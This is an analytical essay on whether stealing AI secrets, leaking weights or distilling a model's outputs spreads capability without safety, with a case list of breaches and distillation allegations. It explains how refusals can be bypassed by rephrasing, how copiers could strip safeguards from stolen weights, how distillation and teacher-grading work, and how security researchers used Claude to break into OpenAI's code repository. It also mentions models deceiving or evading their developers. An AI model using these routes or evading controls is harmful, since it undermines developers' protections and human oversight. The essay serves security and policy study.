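# Does stealing AI capability secrets spread the capability without the safety?

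## The claim, its four premises and the three kinds of safety

The claim that stealing AI secrets spreads capability without safety is part of a wider dispute over how AI companies, mostly American and Chinese, obtain one another's work. A handful of developers build the strongest general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Several of these developers, along with US security agencies, say that rivals copy frontier models through espionage, leaks and training on the models' answers. Some add that the copies keep the original's skills but lose its protections.

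Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, made that second charge on 23 February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese firms of harvesting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. It wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It argued that foreign laboratories could pass the unprotected capabilities on to military and surveillance systems, which authoritarian governments could then use. It said the risk multiplies if the copied models are released for anyone to download.

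Other versions of the claim differ in strength. The same Anthropic post also says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", which testers could check on existing models, whereas "unlikely to retain" is a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, published its *Issue Brief* (2026) on the same day. The brief begins more cautiously, warning of copying capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures, a possibility that hardly anyone would deny. A few pages later, it says that distilled models have learned "little, if any" of the source's safety training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a second model learning frontier capabilities "without inheriting the safeguards". Neither Anthropic's post nor the Forum's brief reports a safety test of a distilled model. Anthropic also argues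 that the episode strengthens the case for US export controls on advanced chips, which the company already supported.

"Theft" is a loose word for some ways of taking AI capabilities. Breaking into a server to take files is clearly theft. Harvesting answers from an account breaches the seller's terms of service, but the technique itself is not illegal, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Straits Times article that carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The argument requires only that the capability is taken without permission. The originator is the party that developed the capability and whatever safety goes with it, and the copier is the party that obtains the capability without the originator's consent.

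### How a model gets its skills and its refusals

A frontier model is a neural network, a program made mostly of numbers. Each number, called a weight, sets the strength of one connection between two small processing units, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. Anyone with the file of trained weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with over 100 contributing experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has absorbed broad knowledge, some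 of it dangerous, but does not consistently answer or refuse questions.

Post-training shapes how the model behaves. The developer trains the base model further on chosen examples of good work (supervised fine-tuning), then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward sometimes comes from human judgements of which answer is better; for maths and code, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. The same process trains the model to refuse some requests. If the developer rewards it for declining to explain how to culture a pathogen, it becomes more likely to decline. The knowledge generally stays in the network, so people can sometimes get at it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Developers can also try to remove the knowledge by filtering the pre-training data or by "unlearning" it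 later, though Bengio and colleagues judge current unlearning methods fragile.

The same numbers, stored in one file, encode both a model's skill at biology and its tendency to refuse to help a poisoner, and more training can change either.

The public uses more than the model file. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The developer can also run safeguards on its own servers, including filters that block harmful requests or answers and monitors that check a user's activity for suspicious patterns.

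### Three kinds of safety

The word "safeguards" in the claim therefore covers things that live in different places, and a thief would meet each of them differently.

Trained safety behaviour is conduct that training has put into the model's weights, such as refusal. System safeguards are protections that run around the model on the developer's machines, such as filters, monitoring and account checks. OpenAI makes this distinction in passing when it separates cyberattacks that the first model would refuse to help with from those that the protections around it would stop. The distinction matters once a model changes hands, because filters are separate software that anyone running the model on their own computers can leave off.

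Safety practices belong to the organisation and include testing models for dangerous abilities, research on making models behave as intended, rules about release, and the readiness to delay a product. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025, which commits the company to act if a model crosses a threshold. Amazon, for instance, promises not to publicly release a model past its thresholds without appropriate risk mitigations. These frameworks are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly, so the originator's practices are less solid than the phrase "the safety that was left behind" suggests.

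The three kinds of safety depend on one another. A company uses its safety practices to decide which refusals to train and which filters to build. Refusals fail often enough that Bengio and colleagues recommend considering several layers, combining a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and monitors. A copier who received only the refusals would have just one of those layers.

### Safety from people and safety from the model

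A second division, which cuts across the first, is between misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, and misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or evading their control. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes preventing misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. For misalignment, it proposes first training the model well, then monitoring and restricting it in case the training failed.

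Anthropic's argument about copying is almost entirely about misuse, with bioweapons, hacking, disinformation and mass surveillance as its examples. For some of these, the originator's main protection was its decision about whom to serve, not the model's refusals. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and a copy built there is free of that restriction even if it refuses other requests.

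The theft argument works differently for misalignment than for misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are discussing future, generally intelligent systems, but the same tension applies to stolen models. If alignment means that a model reliably does what its operator wants, then after a theft it reliably does what the thief wants. A copy could keep all of the originator's work against misalignment and be more useful to a criminal for that reason. Conversely, a copier with no bad intentions might release a model that it had never tested for deception. Evidence about whether copies refuse harmful requests does not address that second worry.

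### The routes by which capability travels

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divides what a thief might want into finished models and the three inputs used to produce them: algorithms, data and hardware. She directs a Georgetown University research centre on emerging technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A list of routes must also cover how the stolen material moves, and four routes matter here.

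Model weights are the most complete secret a thief can take. For today's leading models, the file is probably several terabytes, which makes it awkward but possible to steal. Whoever has it gets the model's abilities without the team, the months of research or the cost of training, and can build further on the model.

Algorithmic insights and code are the knowledge of how to train a better model with a given amount of computing power. Toner points out that such a secret may amount to a few sentences, or even one, in an internal message. Whoever steals it still has to train the model. Much the same is true of stolen datasets, which are an ingredient in training. Stolen chip designs help little without access to the few factories that can make the chips.

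In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers, or outputs, of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own models; Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Today the technique often means prompting the teacher for many worked answers and using them as training data. That can let a copier speed up or skip stages of development, but Toner insists that a copier cannot take a whole model this way, because the student must already exist in some form and the copier needs its own computing power.

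People carry insights in their heads when they change jobs, and much of this movement is lawful. It is the only route that can also carry tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and documents do not fully capture.

Pairing each of these four routes with each of the three kinds of safety gives twelve separate questions, which the usual form of the claim combines into one. The entries below are expectations based on how each route works, and cases and experiments can prove them wrong.

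| Route | Trained safety behaviour | System safeguards | Safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Arrives inside the file. Does it last once the copier trains the model further? | Stay on the originator's servers, unless the thief takes that software too. Would the copier run it? | No obvious path |
| Algorithmic insights and code | Could travel as a recipe. Do the stolen secrets cover safety training? | Could travel as code. Would the copier run it? | Test methods could travel on paper. Would the copier act on the results? |
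| Outputs | Could travel. Do refusals and cautious habits pass from teacher to student? | Do not travel; they only limit which answers the copier can collect | No obvious path |
| People | Could travel as know-how. Do the people who move include safety staff? | Could travel as know-how | Could travel. Do habits of judgement survive a change of employer? |

The weights row doesn't fit the simple slogan, because a thief who takes the weights also takes the refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, notes that many safeguards are in or close to the weights, and warns that an adversary could strip them out and pass on an unconstrained version. That concern is about how easily safety can be removed after the theft, whereas Anthropic claims that distillation never transfers it.

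### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the reasoning from theft to danger runs like this:

1. The theft delivers capability that the copier would not soon have had.
2. The originator's safety does not come with it.
3. The copier does not supply equal safety itself.
4. The originator loses lead time that it would have spent on safety.

Lead here means the time by which one developer is ahead of another at the same level of capability.

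A weak form of the conclusion holds that theft puts a capability into the world sooner, and with less protection, than the originator's own release would have. This form needs premises 1 to 3 and fails if any one of them is false. If the copier was about to have the capability anyway, the theft changed little. If the originator's safety was copied too and stayed in place, the copy is about as safe as the original. If the copier builds equal protection of its own, it doesn't matter whether the originator's was copied. Stolen weights show why premises 2 and 3 must be separate. The refusals are present on the day of the theft, so premise 2 is at least partly false, but premise 3 becomes true if the thief then trains them away.

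In the strong form of the claim, theft also makes the originator less safe by forcing it to hurry, and so lowers safety across the field. This form also requires premise 4. *AI Security Priorities* covers the first half of that premise, warning that adversaries who steal weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage and worsen the race between developers. The second half, that the originator would have spent those months or years on safety, is a prediction about how a company would behave under less pressure, and it needs separate evidence.

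Premise 4 does not depend on premises 2 and 3. Even a careful copier with better filters than the originator's would shorten the originator's lead. Good safety scores for the accused companies' models would therefore count against the weak form but would not reduce the worry about racing.

### What the copier would have built anyway

The effect of the theft is the difference between the model the copier built with stolen help and the model it would have built without it. In most of the public allegations, the copier is a company with its own researchers, chips and release schedule, and it would have released some model anyway, with whatever safety it chose to add. The comparison between the copy and Claude, implied by Anthropic's word "retain", is therefore the wrong one for judging what the theft did.

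The two comparisons can give very different results, as these invented numbers show. Suppose the originator's model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and the copier's distilled model refuses 60. The distilled model refuses 35 fewer than the original. But if the copier's unaided model would also have refused 60, the theft did not reduce refusals, and all the harm comes from the added skill or the earlier date. If the unaided model would have refused only 50, distillation passed on some of the original's caution, though the distilled model may still be more dangerous than the unaided one because it is more skilled. Similarly, a copier that reaches some level of ability in four months with stolen answers, and would have needed nine without them, has brought the danger forward by five months.

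The baseline also depends on who the copier is. Without theft, a criminal group that could never train a frontier model has only what it can download or rent, so stolen weights would give it nearly all of its capability. A large Chinese laboratory has a much higher baseline. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests, calls the companies inventive, and notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. That gap already reflects whatever copying has contributed, so the gap without copying is presumably longer, though nobody outside the companies can tell from the test results by how much.

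The main dispute over premise 1 is how much longer the capability would have taken to develop without theft. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "core" of the accused firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Five months earlier, Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason that Chinese developers follow so closely, and she warned against policy that assumes their advances rest only on theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters review. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain from any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside. The agencies and the Chinese officials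 represent openly competing governments, so the uncertainty that Toner and Just Security acknowledge is a safer starting point.

Premise 4 likewise depends on what the originator would have done with the months it lost to the theft. If it would have used them to test its next model more thoroughly, the theft has reduced safety, but if it would have used them to ship that model and extend its market lead, the theft has cost it money.

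## Documented thefts, leaks and breaches at AI companies

How a theft affects capability or safety depends on what the thief got, and the public record is short enough to go through case by case. Ten cases rest on court papers, company statements or reporting by major news organisations. A jury has convicted one man, another awaits trial, and xAI has sued a third. Security firms carried out two of the break-ins and then reported them. All ten cases concern files, code, conversations or access. None involves copying a model through its answers, which leaves a different kind of evidence and is a separate dispute.

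### Chips and data centres

The best-proven case concerns hardware. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. By then he was also pursuing a career in China, which he had not disclosed to Google. A start-up called Rongshu had offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the indictment's excerpt from a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and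 upgrade it".

The jury found that the files Ding stole covered the hardware and software on which Google trains and runs its large models. They described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The files were not a model, a method for training one, or safety material in any of the three senses set out earlier. The premise that the originator's safety stays behind is therefore only trivially true of Ding's theft, because data centre plans don't include safeguards such as a model's refusals.

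In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding, during the months of copying, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He let the theft counts stand, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities in his business network (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

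It is much less clear whether the theft gave anyone a capability. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This is a defence argument, but the convictions that still stand do not contradict it, since a person can be guilty of stealing a trade secret without building anything from it. The one AI theft that prosecutors have proved to a jury is therefore weak evidence that stealing secrets gives the recipient a capability.

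### Code, research and conversations

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public. They reasoned that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

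Insiders can take the same sort of material when they leave. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The complaint is one side's account, and xAI competes directly with OpenAI.

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a routine software release. The company blamed human error in packaging and said that no customer data or credentials were exposed. The leak is unusual because it included some safety material. Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, and its code includes the checks that ask for permission before the assistant does something risky. Anyone who copied the tool from the leaked files also got those checks, and could keep or delete them.

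Three researchers in India came closer to a frontier developer's technical secrets in July 2026. They worked for a security company called Hacktron and were taking part in OpenAI's bug-bounty scheme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the sequence:

1. On 23 July the researchers found a flaw in how Discourse, the outside software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum, handled certain image files.
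2. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, in a version for qualified security specialists, to write code that would exploit the flaw. It failed.
3. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had produced a working attack.
4. The attack gave them users' sign-in tokens, the strings of characters that prove to a website who someone is. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees.
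5. Through an employee's ChatGPT account they could read files in the company's private code repository, which is called Monorepo.

People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that Monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not the weights. The researchers proposed a harmless edit to a documentation file to prove they had got in, and say they stopped once they realised how sensitive the material was. OpenAI said its review had found "limited reads" of metadata and code changes, and that both flaws were fixed. The team needed less than three days with Claude, and Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, says in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the job would have taken him two to three months without it.

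A thief with the same access could have copied training methods, and also safety-training code if OpenAI keeps it in the same repository and the thief looked for it.

In the latest insider case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, technical progress and product plans. On 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, and charged him with intercepting oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

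Prosecutors later said that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings from September, and that he had uploaded some of them to Dropbox. They said many "may be trade secrets", according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, adds that one recording was of a meeting with a foreign government and that Alfozan had been in touch with the Saudi communications minister.

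The government's case then shrank. In November prosecutors conceded in court that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for another government, though one of them still maintained that his computer held trade-secret material. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, remarking that there was "no spy story" before the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the court has set his trial for 20 January 2027. His lawyers call him an over-curious tinkerer. OpenAI says it found no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*. The contents that prosecutors have specified so far mostly concern business, such as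 a confidential partnership document and talks with a government.

### Access without copying

A person can also use a model, or look around inside a company, without stealing the model itself. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems.

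In this kind of breach, the model stays on the developer's or the vendor's servers, so its trained refusals still apply to the intruders' requests, and the developer can cut them off. But the intruders bypass the developer's control over who can use the model, which may be the main safeguard for a model that the developer has deliberately withheld.

Six months later a security start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic. Its researchers tried for a few days without success, then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through outside business software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) adds that some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral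 had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, and said that it had not reached source code or weights.

The two companies dispute how serious it was, and both have something to gain. Anthropic says its monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accuses the start-up of exaggerating the national-security implications and hiding part of what it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. It also sells AI-driven cyber services to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising, as Infobae points out. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

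Infobae concludes that each laboratory guards its models closely but handles pay and internal chat with the same tools as any manufacturer, such as Slack, and that the intruders all came in through these ordinary business systems. The distinction is useful, but Infobae goes too far when it adds that the models' defences repelled the intruders, because none of them is known to have tested those defences. Hacktron's researchers say they chose to stop, Cathedral says it held back, and the charge against Alfozan is about recording meetings.

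### Weights

Developers have acknowledged two leaks of model weights. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them. Meta conceded that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it kept the process in place.

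The LLaMA leak is the clearest documented case of an unauthorised copy spreading real capability. Meta released a stronger successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download in July 2023, so the leak made a Meta model of that class widely available a little over four months earlier. The leak bypassed Meta's restriction on who could have the files, but safety training was barely at issue because LLaMA was a base model with no trained refusals.

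The second leak happened in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an old Mistral model and said an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

No company, court or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. There is therefore no public example of the most alarming scenario, in which a hostile government runs its own copy of the best American system.

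### How much the silence is worth

The absence of a public case would be reassuring if such thefts usually came to light. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially thinks it 30% likely that some state has stolen a closed frontier model. If 90% of such thefts would have become public by now, the absence of a public case should lower that estimate to about 4%. If only 20% would have, the estimate should fall only to about 26%.

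The known cases suggest that few thefts are discovered. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and Ding copied documents for most of a year. OpenAI's executives knew about the 2023 intrusion for more than a year before the public did. Hacktron and Cathedral are on the record because they chose to report what they had done. A foreign intelligence service would not report itself, and a company that discovered the theft of its weights would worry about investors, customers and regulators before it published anything. US agencies might know of such a theft and classify it.

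Some evidence counts against an undetected theft of frontier weights. The weights fill terabytes, and moving that much data out of a monitored network is harder to hide than copying a few documents. China's best public models still trail the American ones by months, and Anthropic accuses three Chinese firms of harvesting Claude's answers, which a firm would have little need to do if it had the weights. But the lag and the harvesting are only evidence against a theft that benefited commercial developers. An intelligence service could keep a stolen model for its own hackers and analysts without any effect on public benchmarks.

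### RAND's five levels and where the companies stand

Detected thefts provide so little information that the other approach is to ask which attackers a company could keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, provides the usual measure. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from taking its weights.

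| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
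| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company at level 3 should be able to keep out a capable criminal gang, but should expect a major intelligence service to get in with a normal effort.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify it. In Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen, who now directs research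 at a policy institute, also argued that the companies need more government help, including classified threat assessments.

Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI called model security a core priority and said it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. In the replies as reported, neither company disputed the rating.

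Anthropic had already said in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it was investing in stronger protections and did not believe any leading AI developer had reached the necessary level of security. Gupta reports this admission second-hand, but it is stronger evidence than the anonymous rating because a company has little reason to overstate its own weakness. The remark about other developers serves Anthropic's interest and is harder to check.

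Higher levels on the scale require companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control suppliers tightly and let fewer employees near the models. Rosen warned that this would slow the work of adjusting and improving models and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Theft is supposed to leave less time for safety work, but preventing theft uses some of the same time. A developer in a race therefore has a reason to delay the security that would protect its lead.

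RAND's levels describe the protection of weights, and the rest of a company can be much less protected. According to Infobae, Hacktron's team had three people, took less than three days and spent under $3,000 on AI. Level 2 should stop an operation of about that size, but this one reached a repository of algorithmic secrets. The comparison is rough, since one lucky chain of flaws is weak evidence about average defences. It still raises a problem for the scale, because RAND sized its attackers in 2024 by people, months and money. If Pedhapati is right that Claude turned months of his work into days, a gang with a level 3 budget can now attempt more than it could then, and a company could drop to a lower level without changing anything.

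In the same week as the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although it said in a joint statement with other US officials that the risk was not immediate or widespread. Anyone who stole those findings or reached them independently could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data. A finding of this kind might fit in a short document, and a thief could use it without any model weights. It would come with no refusals or filters, so the company's secrecy would be the only safeguard.

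### Which secrets get taken

| Kind of secret | Case | How it got out | Status | Safety material included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Google, 2022–23 | Employee (Ding) | Theft convictions stand; appeal pending | None named |
| Research discussions | OpenAI forum, 2023 | Outside hacker | Reported by the New York Times | Not known |
| Confidential company files | xAI, 2025 | Departing engineer (Li), as alleged | Claim in a civil suit | Not known |
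| Product source code | Claude Code, 2026 | Anthropic's own mistake | Anthropic confirmed it | Yes, the tool's permission checks |
| Algorithmic secrets | OpenAI repository, 2026 | Hacktron, under a bug bounty | OpenAI confirmed limited reads | Not known |
| Meetings | OpenAI, 2026 | Employee (Alfozan), as alleged | Awaiting trial; he denies the charge | Not known |
| Use of a model | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Through a vendor's systems, as reported | Anthropic said it was investigating | Nothing copied, as far as is known |
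| Business records and messages | Anthropic, 2026 | Cathedral, reporting to a bug bounty | Anthropic confirmed it | Not known |
| Weights | LLaMA, 2023 | Someone who had the files | Meta acknowledged it | Little to include: a base model |
| Weights | Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | Mistral confirmed it | Any trained behaviour was in the file |

Outsiders broke in from the internet in three of the ten cases, and in two of those the outsiders were security firms. Nearly all the rest came from employees, customers, vendors or mistakes. Each person took what their position let them reach, which for Ding was chip and data-centre documents. Nothing in these cases suggests that thieves skip safety work on purpose. Most of what they took contained none, and where research or code was involved, nobody outside the companies has a full inventory.

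Both leaks of weights began after the developer had sent the files to people outside the company. Closed developers avoid that risk by keeping their weights to themselves and a few trusted partners, which may explain why there is no public record of a stolen frontier model. That explanation is weaker for theft by states, because RAND's top two security levels are meant to stop attackers who can break in and take the weights without being given access.

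## Distillation allegations and how much capability they account for

Distillation leaves no stolen file to find, so the evidence is mostly the accuser's records of user accounts and resemblances between the two models. The first premise is that the copier gains a capability it would not soon have had. Whether the allegations support it depends on how much one model can learn from another's answers.

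### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows. In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the developer trains the student to match all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives token w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training adjusts the student to reduce this sum over all tokens:

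−Σ p(w) log q(w)

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher continues "the drug lowers blood" with "pressure" 80% of the time and "sugar" 15% of the time, the student learns both continuations and how much likelier the first is.

A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the token that the teacher picked. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers therefore cannot use the original method. They train instead on the teacher's text, which developers call synthetic data. The student learns from each picked token w by reducing −log q(w). Over many answers to the same prompt, the average of that quantity approaches the full sum above, so a copier can partly make up for the hidden probabilities by collecting more answers.

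A developer who works this way today goes through roughly five steps:

1. It collects prompts, such as exam questions or programming tasks. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks this is now often the hardest part.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It discards bad answers and tidies or translates the rest.
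4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning.
5. It improves the student further by reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small version of this in a November 2024 paper, according to The Straits Times. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on these examples.

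The teacher's reasoning is usually more useful to a copier than its answers, because a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers, shows the steps in order and the corrections along the way. Lambert thinks that answers without traces would be very hard to train on. Developers have responded by hiding the traces. Google stopped showing Gemini's to users, and Claude now gives a summary instead. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported in October that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's service that let them move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

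A copier can also use the stronger model, the teacher, as a grader. No program can check an essay or a legal memo, so the copier has the teacher score the student model's work against a list of criteria, then trains the student to earn higher scores. The student picks up the teacher's preferences without training on any of the teacher's writing. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude in this way. Lambert doubts that grading adds much, because the scores are noisy and the best models cost too much to use at that scale.

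### Where distillation breaks the rules

A customer who distills another company's model is bound by the seller's contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission.

Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean something worse than a breach of terms. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on abuse of Claude, defines it as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. The report says such campaigns typically depend on networks of fake accounts, which their operators open with stolen credit cards or login details. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers, whereas training on paid-for answers in breach of contract is ordinarily a civil matter. According to Interconnects,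 American academics and builders of open models worried about contract clauses against such training in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded because no company took action against the smaller ones.

### The allegations in order

The first prominent case was DeepSeek. As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with the Chinese company taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of training on OpenAI's outputs. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly made the same accusation. OpenAI repeated it in a February 2026 memo to Congress, alleging that DeepSeek used disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder.

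Google also said on 12 February that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly.

On 23 February Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese firms: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had matched internet addresses, request metadata and payment patterns, and that other companies had seen the same actors. It also said that some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. The MiniMax case has the closest link to a product, because Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly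 half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic published only a summary of its findings, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

The US government added its own allegations on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

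In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had yet found, in a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by the American think tank SCSP. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified such counts.

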